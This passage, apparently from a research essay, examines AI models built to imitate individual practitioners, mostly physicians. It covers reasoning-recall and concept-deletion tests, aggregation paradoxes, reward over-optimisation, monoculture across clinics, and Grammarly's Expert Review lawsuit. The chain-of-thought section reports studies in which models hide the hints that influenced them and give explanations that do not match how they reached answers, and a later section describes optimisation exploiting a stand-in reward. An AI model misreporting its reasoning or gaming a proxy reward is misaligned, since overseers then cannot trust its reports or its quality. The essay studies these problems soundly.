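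JudgeMeNot and Med-Shicheng use more recent versions of these tests, but in both, people and classifiers can still recognise a practitioner by phrasing. A better recognition test would have a third party rewrite all the answers in one neutral style before the judges read them.

### Experts' reasons and the causes of their decisions

Matching a practitioner's reasons for a judgement requires knowing them, and asking the practitioner is not a reliable way to learn them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often explain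 their choices by working out what would plausibly have caused them, as an observer would, so their explanations are right only when the plausible cause is the real one.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi described a different problem in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell". For example, we can pick out a friend's face among thousands without being able to say how. Experts with tacit knowledge give incomplete reasons, rather than wrong ones like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers. A physician might correctly write that a patient "looked unwell" but leave out the slight greyness of the skin that prompted the judgement. A model trained on that note can learn the phrase, but the note contains no information about the patient's skin.

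Experts' explanations can still be useful evidence. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report what they are attending to during a task much more reliably than why they did something earlier. A recording of a physician thinking aloud over a case is therefore better evidence of the grounds for their judgement than a questionnaire afterwards or someone else's reconstruction of their reasoning. But even a good recording would miss influences the physician didn't notice.

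### A model's reasons and the causes of its answers

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called a chain of thought. It is tempting to compare this text with the practitioner's notes and treat a match as proof of shared grounds. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MedCaseReasoning*, provide a measure that could serve this purpose, though they used it on case reports by many clinicians:

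reasoning recall = the clinician's stated reasons that appear in the model's reasoning ÷ all the clinician's stated reasons

In one case, a patient with Wilson disease, a disorder of copper metabolism, became psychotic after a liver transplant. The clinicians ruled out three other causes before diagnosing schizophrenia. A small Llama model considered only one of the three and got the diagnosis wrong. After fine-tuning on clinicians' reasoning, it covered all three and got the diagnosis right. Across the test cases, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 64% recall, the share of the clinicians' reasons that a model mentions. Recall doesn't penalise additional reasons, so a model could raise its score by mentioning everything, and it shows only that the model wrote a reason down.

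Models often leave out what influenced them when they explain their answers. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers slip a suggested answer into a question. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another experiment, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. It partly used a kind of stored table for sums of roughly that size, but when asked, it described carrying digits as taught at school. Much as with the stockings, the model gave a plausible explanation that didn't match how it had reached its answer.

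*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 reasoning models followed a misleading hint. A developer reading only the final answers would have missed more than half of these influences. The longer "thinking" text revealed many of them, but in 11.8% of cases the model acknowledged the hint in neither place. Barez and colleagues report other researchers' caution that such tests can overstate the problem, because a model may have used a hint without its written reasoning being false in other respects.

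A more direct test is to remove a stated reason and check whether the answer changes. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six models 150 medical exam questions and had them name the clinical concepts behind each answer. They then deleted each concept from the question in turn. One question described a newborn with abnormal facial features and a defect of the great vessels of the heart. GPT-4o-mini cited both, but changed its answer only when the heart defect was deleted. Across all six models, only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a similar experiment by Afolabi and colleagues, in which only about 10% of the steps in a chain of thought individually affected the answer.

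These low figures do not prove that the other reasons were invented, because when three signs all point to the same disease, deleting any one of them should leave a good doctor's diagnosis unchanged. This may also explain why Bolla and colleagues found that fewer deletions mattered when the model was right (21%) than when it was wrong (40%). They also report that pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. However, a single model answering the same question repeatedly shared only 3 to 14% of its cited concepts between runs. Either the models' stated reasons are very unstable, or the count treats different wordings of the same reason as different reasons.

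The test lacks a human comparison. A researcher could give the practitioner the same altered cases and count how often the model and the practitioner change their decisions together. If both ignore the facial features and respond to the heart defect, they share something important about how they decide. This is the second standard, and it provides better evidence about the grounds for their decisions than comparing their explanations, because it does not depend on the practitioner's self-knowledge or on whether the model accurately describes how it decided. The main drawback is the time it takes the practitioner. Testing five facts in 40 cases would take 200 extra decisions, and someone would have to disguise the cases so that the practitioner did not remember the first answer. The comparison is also impossible for practitioners who have died, as three of Med-Shicheng's five doctors had.

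### Which version of the practitioner

Each of these tests compares the model with a correct answer, but a practitioner can supply more than one. For example, a physician might send a patient home at four in the morning but would have kept the same patient overnight on a normal afternoon. After reading about similar patients and talking to a colleague, the physician might conclude that both choices were wrong and that a nurse should have visited the next day.

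An expert's actual decisions are the easiest target to model, because ordinary files record them. This target suits an audit, where the model has to predict what a physician will do tonight, including the effects of tiredness. A model that leaves out the physician's lapses is inaccurate for this purpose.

The expert at their best is a better target for a system that will treat patients. A developer could approximate it by using decisions made under good conditions, or by having the expert judge each case several times and taking the most frequent answer. Goldberg's formulas similarly kept a clinician's general policy and dropped the lapses. A model with this target should agree with the expert's usual answers more often than the expert's individual decisions do, so a corrected agreement above 1 would be a good sign.

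Where values are at stake, an expert's judgement after reflection is the most attractive target, but also the hardest to measure. The researchers in *TASTE* came close to obtaining it when they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. But an expert who reflects may replace a sound intuition with a reason that is merely easy to state, and one who discusses a case may defer to a confident colleague. People's descriptions of themselves are even less reliable. *Cognibit* (2026), which describes a social app built on digital twins, warns that calibrating a twin from self-reports may capture the person its user hopes to be.

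Dennett's answer about robots shows how much the choice of target can matter. If the target was the view he had defended for decades, the model was right and the experts who chose its answer were good judges. If the target was what he thought when asked, the model was wrong, and more training on the same books would probably have made it more confident in the wrong answer. Developers should therefore choose the target before testing. Otherwise, they can explain away almost any mismatch by saying that the practitioner had a bad day or changed their mind.

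## Learning one practitioner's errors

A practitioner model can match its practitioner closely and still give bad advice, because the practitioner may be wrong. Closer imitation fixes overfitting but doesn't correct the practitioner's own mistakes.

### Accidents in the files and mistakes by the physician

Suppose a hospital trains a model on 60 of one physician's chest-pain cases. The physician ordered a heart scan for three patients who happened to be teachers, and the model learns to order scans for teachers. Held-out cases will reveal this error, because the physician doesn't order scans for new patients because they are teachers. Training on more cases should correct it.

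The same physician also believes that young women with chest pain hardly ever have heart disease, and sends them home without a blood test. The held-out cases come from the same files and contain the same decision, so a model that sends young women home will score well on them. Training on more of the physician's cases will only strengthen the pattern. A less faithful model might be safer, since it could fall back on the base model's general medical knowledge and order the test. To discover the mistake, the hospital needs information beyond the physician's decisions, such as what later happened to those women.

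### One physician, a copy and a panel of five

Simple arithmetic shows how much copying and averaging can each achieve. Suppose physicians estimate how many days each patient will need in hospital:

estimate = right answer + b + e

Here b is expert bias, the physician's stable tendency to estimate too high or too low, and e is occasion noise. Across physicians, b averages zero and has a variance of 4, which means a standard deviation of two days. The noise e also averages zero with a variance of 4, and it is independent of b. The measure of accuracy is mean squared error, the average squared difference between the estimates and the right answers. For a physician picked at random:

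mean squared error = average of (b + e)² = variance of b + variance of e = 4 + 4 = 8

A copy that always gives the physician's usual estimate has the same bias but no noise, so its error is 4. Goldberg's formulas outperformed the clinicians they modelled for much the same reason. Averaging the estimates of several independent physicians reduces both bias and noise, because it divides the variance of each by the number of physicians.

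| Source of the estimate | Error from bias | Error from noise | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One physician | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Noise-free copy of one physician | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Average of two physicians | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Average of five physicians | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Average of five noise-free copies | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

On these assumptions, a perfect copy of one physician is only as accurate as the average of two real physicians' judgements. Averaging five runs of the copy doesn't improve accuracy, because the bias is the same every time. Averaging copies of five different physicians is the most accurate option, because copying removes the noise and averaging reduces the bias.

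### When experts share their mistakes

Averaging works less well when physicians err in the same direction, as they might if they trained at the same hospital. If ρ is the correlation between any two physicians' biases, the error of an average of n physicians is:

mean squared error = 4 · [1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n + 4/n

The last term is the noise, which disappears for noise-free copies.

| Correlation between biases | Five physicians | Five noise-free copies | Unlimited copies |
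|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 4 |

When the physicians' biases have a correlation of 0.75, the average of five real physicians is no better than a copy of one. If they all share exactly the same bias, the average is worse than the copy.

The same formula gives the number of independent opinions a panel is worth, n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied it to nine language models from seven families. The models answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. The models' majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time,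 against 71.8% for the best single model. On two other sets of questions, the best model beat the models' majority verdict by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. The human annotators disagreed on many of the questions, so some of the shared "errors" may have been defensible readings.

Pooling judgements has worked better with doctors. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, combined independent lists of possible diagnoses for online cases. Groups as small as two outperformed individual physicians, and accuracy rose with group size up to nine. Groups of non-specialists also beat individual specialists on cases in the specialists' own fields. This weakens the case for copying a single specialist, although the cases were tidy and had known answers.

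### Choosing a better expert

The strongest reason to follow one practitioner is that some practitioners are much better than others. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) found that pooled mammogram readings outperformed even the best radiologist. But a later study of more than 20,000 breast and skin cancer diagnoses by over 140 doctors, summarised in the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*, found that a group could beat its best member only when the members were similarly accurate. When their accuracy differed too much, it was better to rely on the best diagnostician.

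In the hospital-stay example, the error of 4 is an average across copies of randomly chosen physicians, but individual copies vary widely. A copy of a physician who always estimates four days too many has an error of 16, while a copy of an unbiased physician has none. If biases follow a bell curve, about 47% of physicians have a bias small enough (under 1.3 days either way) for a perfect copy to beat the average of five independent physicians, but it is difficult to know which physicians these are.

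In *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, Goldstein, McAfee and Suri tested whether past results can identify the best judges in advance. They studied fantasy soccer, in which each participant manages an imaginary team and every week names one player as captain, whose points count double. Using earlier seasons, they ranked 61,635 managers by expected skill, then calculated how many points a newcomer would have earned over the next season by copying other managers' choices of captain. Copying a random manager would have earned 212 points on average, copying the crowd's most popular choice about 280, and copying a random member of the top ten 302.

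Following a small group of good managers was safer than following any one of them. When Goldstein and colleagues chose the captain most popular among the top-ranked managers, groups of every size up to 10,000 earned more than 300 points, although 93% of the 10,000 managers individually earned less than that. This favours modelling several proven practitioners rather than one.

Many practitioners never receive a reliable score, unlike soccer managers, who get a public one every week. Developers therefore tend to choose practitioners by reputation, as Med-Shicheng's developers did. Even someone with a good record can be wrong on a particular question. In *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, the crowd's answer was more accurate than about 65% of individual answers on average. The crowd was also more consistent than individuals, and even the best individuals occasionally did badly.

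### Three judges and a contradictory verdict

Averaging practitioners' judgements works for a single number, such as days in hospital, but it can ruin a plan whose parts depend on one another. One surgeon might stop a patient's blood thinners today and operate in a few days, while another would continue the drugs and not operate. Either plan could be reasonable, but continuing the drugs and operating anyway could cause dangerous bleeding.

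Majority voting has the same weakness. List (2009) illustrates it in *The theory of judgment aggregation* with an example from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if the contract prohibited a certain action and the defendant did it.

| | The contract prohibited the action | The defendant did it | The defendant is liable |
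|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly from their own view of the case. Yet a majority accepts that the contract prohibited the action, and a majority accepts that the defendant did it, while a majority rejects the conclusion that the defendant is liable. The defendant therefore loses if the court votes on the two premises but wins if it votes on the verdict.

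Giving a stroke patient a clot-dissolving drug requires both that a clot caused the stroke and that the symptoms began recently. Suppose one physician thinks both conditions hold, a second thinks only the first does, and a third thinks only the second does. A model trained on the majority's answer to each question would learn that both conditions hold but that the patient should not have the drug. This contradiction is a particular danger when training on case reasoning, because developers might pool the findings, diagnosis, treatment principle and prescription separately.

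No voting rule avoids the problem entirely. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit proved that, for questions linked in this way, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It accepts any combination of consistent individual views.
- It always produces a complete and consistent set of group views.
- It decides every question by the same criterion, using only the individual views on that question.
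- It gives everyone equal weight.

A court can avoid contradicting itself by relaxing a condition, for example by voting on the premises and deducing the verdict from them. Following one consistent person also works, because it no longer requires giving everyone equal weight. Coherence is a good reason to keep one practitioner's plan intact, but it is not evidence that the plan is right. Although a model of Judge 2 would not contradict itself in this case, it would still be wrong if the defendant had done it.

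### Optimising against a stand-in

So far we have assumed that the model copies the practitioner perfectly, but real training adds errors. No physician can rate millions of draft answers, so developers often optimise the practitioner model against a reward model as a proxy for the physician's approval. Med-Shicheng used resemblance to the doctors' records for a similar purpose.

Suppose the stand-in gives slightly too much credit for length. Among ten ordinary drafts, the one with the highest score will probably be good. Among 10,000, a few will be extremely long, and the extra credit may outweigh their poor advice. The harder developers search for a high score, the more they select answers that the stand-in overrates. Researchers call the resulting loss of real quality over-optimisation.

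*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) simulated human annotators with a large reward model, whose scores counted as the truth. Smaller reward models learned from its preferences. As the researchers optimised harder against a smaller model, the large model's score first rose and then fell.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the damage depends on the amount of data. They proved, for a simplified model of training, that:

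gain in true quality ≤ s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

In this formula, s is the spread in quality among possible answers, and M is the number of comparisons in the training data. K measures how far optimisation may move the model from its starting point, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. While K is smaller than the logarithm in the brackets, further optimisation can help. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the data cannot support more improvement, and the stand-in's flaws may start to do harm.

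In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable true score rose roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. At that rate, 500 times as many comparisons increase the score by only about 40%. A practitioner's few hundred comparisons may therefore provide a good part of the possible benefit, as long as the developers stop optimising early. The pattern also held when random noise reversed about a third of the preferences, so comparisons from an inconsistent practitioner may still be useful.

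*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that scoring answers with several reward models instead of one also helps. But these remedies bring the stand-in closer to the practitioner's approval, which may be a poor guide to what is good for the patient. In the simulations, the large reward model's judgements were correct by definition. If they had come from a physician who disliked testing young women for heart disease, more comparisons would have trained the stand-in to score such testing lower, and every reward model in the group would have learned the same preference.

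### Infertility treatment in Chengdu

*The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (Liu, Long and colleagues, November 2025) shows how a training signal can improve the decisions it measures without improving physicians' opinion of the result. The study used 8,201 records from one hospital in Chengdu, China. The records reflect the hospital's practice rather than one doctor's, but a single practitioner's files would raise the same difficulty.

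The team first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter medical model to write out its reasoning and then recommend treatment. The training examples combined decisions from the records with reasoning written by a language model, which was guided by six examples that two expert physicians had prepared. The team then trained the medical model further with Group Relative Policy Optimization, the reinforcement learning method that Med-Shicheng also used. The reward counted matches with the recorded type of infertility, treatment strategy, drug regimen for stimulating the ovaries, and starting dose, but did not score the reasoning. A dose within 25 units of the recorded one received full credit, and one 26 to 50 units away received half.

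Physicians then compared the two models on 100 cases without knowing which had written each answer.

| | Fine-tuned model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 76.69% | 77.14% |
| Accuracy on treatment strategy | 73.81% | 76.49% |
| Accuracy on drug regimen | 63.70% | 62.36% |
| Physicians' rating of reasoning, out of 5 | 4.17 | 4.08 |
| Physicians' rating of feasibility, out of 5 | 4.21 | 4.09 |
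| Answers with invented or irrelevant content | 18.6% | 15.0% |
| Chosen as the best response | 51.2% | 26.2% |

The reviewers chose the hospital's original plan as the best response in the remaining 22.7% of selections.

The gain in accuracy was tiny, with 22 more correct strategies and 11 fewer correct regimens across about 820 test cases. The drops in the ratings for reasoning and feasibility were also small, though statistically significant. The model's answers contained less made-up information after reinforcement learning. Physicians chose the fine-tuned model's answer about twice as often, which is the clearest result.

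Liu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning let the reasoning drift because the reward didn't depend on it. This is plausible, but they didn't test a reward that included reasoning, or check whether the ratings fell steadily as training continued. The drop in accuracy on regimens has a more specific explanation: the reward counted every regimen except the recorded one as wrong, though several may be valid for the same patient.

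The reviewers had a low opinion of the original plans. This may be partly because the models' plans came with long explanations. Still, reinforcement learning was pushing the model towards decisions that other physicians seldom thought best. The study did not measure pregnancies or complications, so it does not show whether the original plans or the reviewers were right.

### Checking against outcomes and guidelines

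Patient outcomes, where available, are the best way to correct an expert's bias. In the hospital-stay example, suppose that actual stays vary around the best possible estimate with a standard deviation of five days. After 100 completed cases, the hospital could estimate the average bias of a noise-free copy to within about one day. Subtracting that bias would reduce the copy's mean squared error from 4 to about 0.25, which is lower than the error from averaging copies of five independent physicians. The corrected model would be more useful, although it would match the physician's judgement less closely. Bias is also easier to correct in a model than in a person, whose noise makes it harder to detect.

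This calculation assumes that the bias is the same for every patient. If the physician overestimates for old patients and underestimates for young ones, the hospital needs enough cases of each. Outcomes can also be missing because of the decision the hospital wants to check. A young woman sent home without a blood test may have her heart attack diagnosed elsewhere, and the physician's own files won't show that it was missed.

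Guidelines are available immediately and can catch gross errors, such as a dangerous dose. But they are pooled judgement, and a good practitioner sometimes departs from them for a reason. A system that automatically corrected every departure would add nothing to the guideline. A sensible system would block the few choices that are never acceptable and, for other departures, show the guideline next to the practitioner model's recommendation.

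### Showing several models and flagging disagreement

A hospital could also show a physician the recommendations of several practitioner models side by side. Unlike averaging, this keeps each plan intact, and it can preserve a correct minority answer that a vote would discard. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 general models was right on 84.3% of multiple-choice questions, against 90.5% for the best single model, while at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. The last figure overstates the benefit, because 15 answers to a multiple-choice question will often include the right one by luck, and the reader still has to recognise it.

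The models also need to make different mistakes. When models in the Colombian study failed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Models with a common origin can be even more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both missed. Five adapters on one base model may therefore share the base's errors even if the physicians have little in common, and the problem grows if many institutions use that base. Developers should measure how strongly the panel's errors correlate on cases with known outcomes before relying on it.

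Disagreement among the models is a good reason to ask a person to look again, but agreement is much weaker evidence that no second look is needed. In Kohli's first set of questions, all nine models gave the same answer 319 times, and 90.9% of those answers were right. If equally accurate models had made their errors independently, their unanimous answers would have been right about 99.99% of the time. A system that flagged only disagreements would have missed the 29 unanimous mistakes.

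### Questions that one practitioner should not settle

Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, distinguish preferences, on which a person has the final say, from judgements, which are held to external standards. Under this distinction, a practitioner does not have the final say on most of what a practitioner model decides. When the model predicts whether an elderly patient with pneumonia will get worse at home, good records of similar patients should count for more than one physician's impression. How much the patient dreads another hospital stay is her own preference, and the physician's general attitude to hospitals should not replace it.

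Relying on an individual's judgement is most justified when evidence is lacking, for example when a patient has an unusual combination of illnesses that no study has covered. The physician must still decide, and a model of an experienced physician may be more useful than an average of general opinion. But if a trial later shows that such patients do badly at home, the developers should change the model's recommendation even if the physician has not changed theirs.

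## Using one practitioner's judgement in many places

If a physician wrongly sends young women with chest pain home, the error affects only that physician's patients, and some of those women will get a better answer elsewhere. But hundreds of clinics can use a model of the same physician at once, so a woman who seeks a second opinion at another clinic may get the same wrong answer.

### Three clinics and one missed diagnosis

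Suppose three clinics each miss a disease in 10% of the patients who have it. If they err independently, all three will miss it in 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) of the patients with the disease who visit all three. If they share one model that also misses 10%, all three will miss it in 10% of those patients, a hundred times as many. An audit of any single clinic would find no change, because each clinic still misses 10%.

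Real clinics don't err independently, since some patients are hard for all of them to diagnose. Suppose 80% of patients have typical symptoms, and each clinic misses 5% of them. The other 20% have unusual symptoms, and each clinic misses 30% of those. Each clinic still misses 10% of patients overall, but 0.55% of patients are now missed by all three. That is more than if the clinics' errors were fully independent, but still far below 10%.

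A shared model might also be more accurate than the clinics. If it misses only 5% of cases, and one correct diagnosis is enough, the risk of a missed diagnosis falls from 10% to 5% for a patient who visits one clinic but rises from 0.55% to 5% for a patient who visits all three. If every patient visits either one clinic or all three, the separate clinics miss fewer patients overall only when more than about 53% visit all three. Probably few do, so in this example the shared model is better on average, though worse for patients who visit every clinic.

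### Bommasani's measure

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, give a way to measure this effect, which they call outcome homogenisation:

H = share of people whom every decision-maker fails ÷ product of the decision-makers' failure rates

The product is the share of people whom everyone would fail if failures were independent. H is therefore 1 for the independent clinics, 5.5 for those that share some hard patients, and 100 for those that share a model.

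The more accurate shared model has an H of 400 (0.05 ÷ 0.05³), although it fails half as many people as the first one. Bommasani and colleagues wanted a measure that would reveal shared failures even when accuracy is high, but H can mislead on its own. Anyone who reports it should also report the share of people whom every system fails.

The team used H to test whether models that share training data fail the same people. In one experiment, separate models predicted Americans' employment, health insurance coverage, and income relative to the poverty line. The models learned either from the same people's records or from those of different people in the same population. Sharing records generally increased H but hardly changed average error rates. H was also higher for individuals than for racial groups, where it stayed close to 1. A hospital that compared its models' errors only by race or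 sex could therefore overlook patients whom every model fails.

Sharing a base model had mixed effects. In tests on photographs, models trained from scratch failed the same people more often than models adapted from a shared base, the opposite of what the team expected. In tests on text, a method that left 99.92% of the base model's weights unchanged produced about as much homogenisation as full fine-tuning. LoRA adapters also leave the base weights unchanged, so this is mildly reassuring for a hospital with several practitioner adapters on one base. But the models were small, the tasks were simple classification, and the text tests compared only groups, so the hospital can't assume that H is low for its adapters without measuring it.

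### When a more accurate model makes decisions worse

Sharing can also reduce the quality of decisions when people compete for the same options. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, imagine two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked remaining candidate. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm. The evaluators rank candidates independently, whereas the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking.

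Research funders could face the same choice between their own evaluators and a shared model of one excellent evaluator. Suppose two funders each back one of three proposals, worth 10, 2 and 1. Their own evaluators rank the best proposal first 57% of the time, and the shared model 60%. Both sets of rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard formula in which each wrongly ordered pair divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor, here 2 for the evaluators and 2.2 for the shared model. The table gives the average value of the proposal a funder backs.

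| This funder uses | Other funder uses its own evaluator | Other funder uses the model |
|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluator | 5.34 | 5.25 |
| The shared model | 5.52 | 5.30 |

Each funder does better with the model, whatever the other does, so both adopt it. They then get 5.30 each, less than the 5.34 each they would have got by keeping their own evaluators. The loss comes from the second choice. If the model ranks the best proposal last, neither funder will back it, whereas a second evaluator might have spotted it. Both funders pass over the best proposal 12.4% of the time with the shared model and 11.6% of the time with separate evaluators.

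Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen at any level of human accuracy, given two conditions:

- When two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either ranking is better, on average, than the second choice on the same ranking.
- Whoever chooses second does better, on average, if whoever chose first used a less accurate ranking.

The proof starts with an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well with the algorithm or its own evaluator. So when both firms use the algorithm, each does only as well as it would by using its own evaluator while its rival used the algorithm. By the second condition, a firm using its own evaluator does better when its rival also uses an evaluator, so both firms would gain if both abandoned the algorithm. If the algorithm is made very slightly more accurate,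 each firm has a definite reason to adopt it, but most of the loss remains.

The conditions don't always hold. Sharing a ranking does no harm under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula from pairs to whole rankings. In one simulation with 15 candidates, a firm did better with its competitor's ranking than with an independent one of equal accuracy. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the evaluators, both firms gain from using it.

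The losses also tend to be small in realistic examples. Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate a loss of about 4% in one case with three candidates, though they construct others where it is far larger. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in a hiring market with shared advice and concludes that the risk to overall welfare does not seem grave. That conclusion is about the total value of everyone hired, which can stay high even when every employer rejects the same few applicants.

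This argument applies better to evaluators than to physicians, because one funder's choice removes a proposal from the other's list, while two doctors can both make the right diagnosis. In medicine, the main drawback of a shared model is losing a useful second opinion.

### General models are alike too

Many clinics that reject a practitioner model will rely on a general model that thousands of other clinics also use, rather than on independent human judgement. General models make similar mistakes even when different companies build them, as the study of Colombian law found.

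Kohli's nine models were all wrong on 29 of 1,000 questions, or 2.9%. Even if each model had erred on 40% of the questions, all nine would have been wrong on only about 0.03% of them if their errors were independent, so H is probably above 100. Some of those 29 questions were open to dispute, but buying general models from several companies still provides much less variety than the number of companies suggests.

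Models of different practitioners could restore some variety. Suppose each practitioner model misses 10% of patients, independently of the others, and each of the three clinics picks a model at random.

| Practitioner models available | Patients whom all three clinics miss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 3.25% |
| 5 | 0.93% |
| 10 | 0.44% |
| 50 | 0.16% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few models, but only if clinics use them about equally. If ten models are available and 80% of clinics choose the most famous practitioner's, 5.5% of patients will be missed by all three clinics, which is more than if clinics were split evenly between two models. A shared base model can also cancel the benefit. If it causes every adapter to miss the same 5% of patients, adding practitioners can never reduce the share missed by all three clinics below 5%.

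The variety of models in use therefore depends largely on who chooses the practitioners. A company that sells practitioner models has a commercial reason to offer a few famous names. Hospitals may copy one another's choices. Individual users might choose more varied models, but In the Moment's researchers found that medics trust systems that decide as they do. If other users do the same, each will tend to pick a model that repeats their own mistakes. A user who sees only one model also gets no second opinion, however varied other users' models are. Showing users a second model that often disagrees with the first on difficult cases would help them more than adding another practitioner to an already long list.

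Differences between clinics can still help patients who see only one doctor, because they expose mistakes. Researchers can compare what happens to young women with chest pain when some clinics test them and others send them home. If every clinic uses the same model, researchers have no second group to compare, and the mistake could last for years.

### Judgement fixed in time

Practitioners change their minds when they read new research, talk to colleagues or see a treatment fail. A practitioner model keeps the judgement in its training files until someone retrains it. If medical findings change at random at the 1 to 3% a year that Miller estimated, 10 to 26% of a disease profile will be out of date after ten years.

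Three of Med-Shicheng's five doctors are dead, so they can no longer revise their opinions. If researchers discover that a herb one of them often used is dangerous alongside a new drug, somebody else must decide what the doctor would have prescribed instead. The doctor's students may be the best people to ask, but they would be giving their own judgement under their teacher's name.

Updating the general medical knowledge underneath a practitioner's adapter isn't simple either. If a developer replaces the base model with a newer one, the old adapter no longer fits, and the developer has to train a new one from the same files. The resulting model will combine current medical knowledge with decisions the practitioner made many years ago, and the practitioner never approved that combination.

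If the practitioner is still living, the developer can add new cases, but the practitioner may have used the model when deciding them. If a physician accepts the model's suggestion in 70 of 100 cases without much thought, those 70 records mostly repeat what the model had already learned. Jack Myers found that even the far more limited program he worked with changed how he diagnosed. A developer could reduce this problem by having the practitioner decide a random sample of cases before seeing the model's answer, and giving those cases more weight in retraining.

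A fixed judgement has some advantages. Researchers can test it thoroughly, and it won't get worse as the practitioner gets tired or old. A hospital might sensibly prefer a surgeon's judgement at 50 to their judgement at 80. But the hospital should then label the model with the date of the judgement as well as the surgeon's name, and decide in advance what new evidence would make it withdraw the model.

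### Trainees who learn from the copy

A practitioner model can discuss cases with thousands of students at any hour. Harvard Business School offers something similar in Foundry, an online boot camp it launched in April 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026), students can ask AI versions of professors for advice on their business ideas and practise their pitches on them. The programme's director values the chance for students to rehearse before they meet a real investor. This is a good use of an imperfect copy, because a bad answer does the student little harm.

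Learning a profession's judgement from such a model is riskier. An apprentice sees the master hesitate, make mistakes and change a treatment that isn't working. Most files record little of this, so a student who learns from the model may hold the master's conclusions with more confidence than the master did. Students may also think that reasoning reconstructed by a developer was the master's own.

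If many medical schools use the same model, their graduates will also tend to make the same mistakes, and averaging their opinions would correct fewer errors. The physicians would remain more alike even if the model were turned off, and some of them would eventually supply the files for the next generation of practitioner models.

Teachers can limit these effects by asking students to commit to a decision before they see the model's, and by including cases the master got wrong. Students would probably learn more from comparing models of two masters who disagree than from imitating either one.

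### Grammarly's Expert Review

Practitioners may not want companies to reproduce their judgement. In August 2025 Grammarly, a writing assistant, launched Expert Review, a tool that offered paying customers comments under the names of real writers and academics, including the novelist Stephen King and the journalist Julia Angwin. Engadget reports in *Grammarly has disabled its tool offering generative-AI feedback credited to real writers* that the company based these imitations on publicly available information from other companies' language models.

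Angwin's complaint, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), describes how the tool worked. When a user uploaded some writing, the tool displayed the message "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin". Short comments such as "Sharpen the opening" then appeared beside the text under her name. Clicking a comment opened a longer suggestion "inspired by" her, with sample wording the user could insert. Angwin alleges that the company never asked her or hundreds of others for permission, and that she found out only from another journalist's article.

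Angwin sued Grammarly's parent company, Superhuman, in a federal court in New York on March 11, 2026, on behalf of everyone whose name the tool had used without consent. The company withdrew the tool that week. Its chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, said it would find a way to give experts control over how it represented them, but called the legal claims meritless, according to press reports collected in Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice*. The product had carried a disclaimer that references to experts did not indicate affiliation or endorsement. In June 2026, Law360's page tracking the case, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), listed a report of the filing but no report of a decision.

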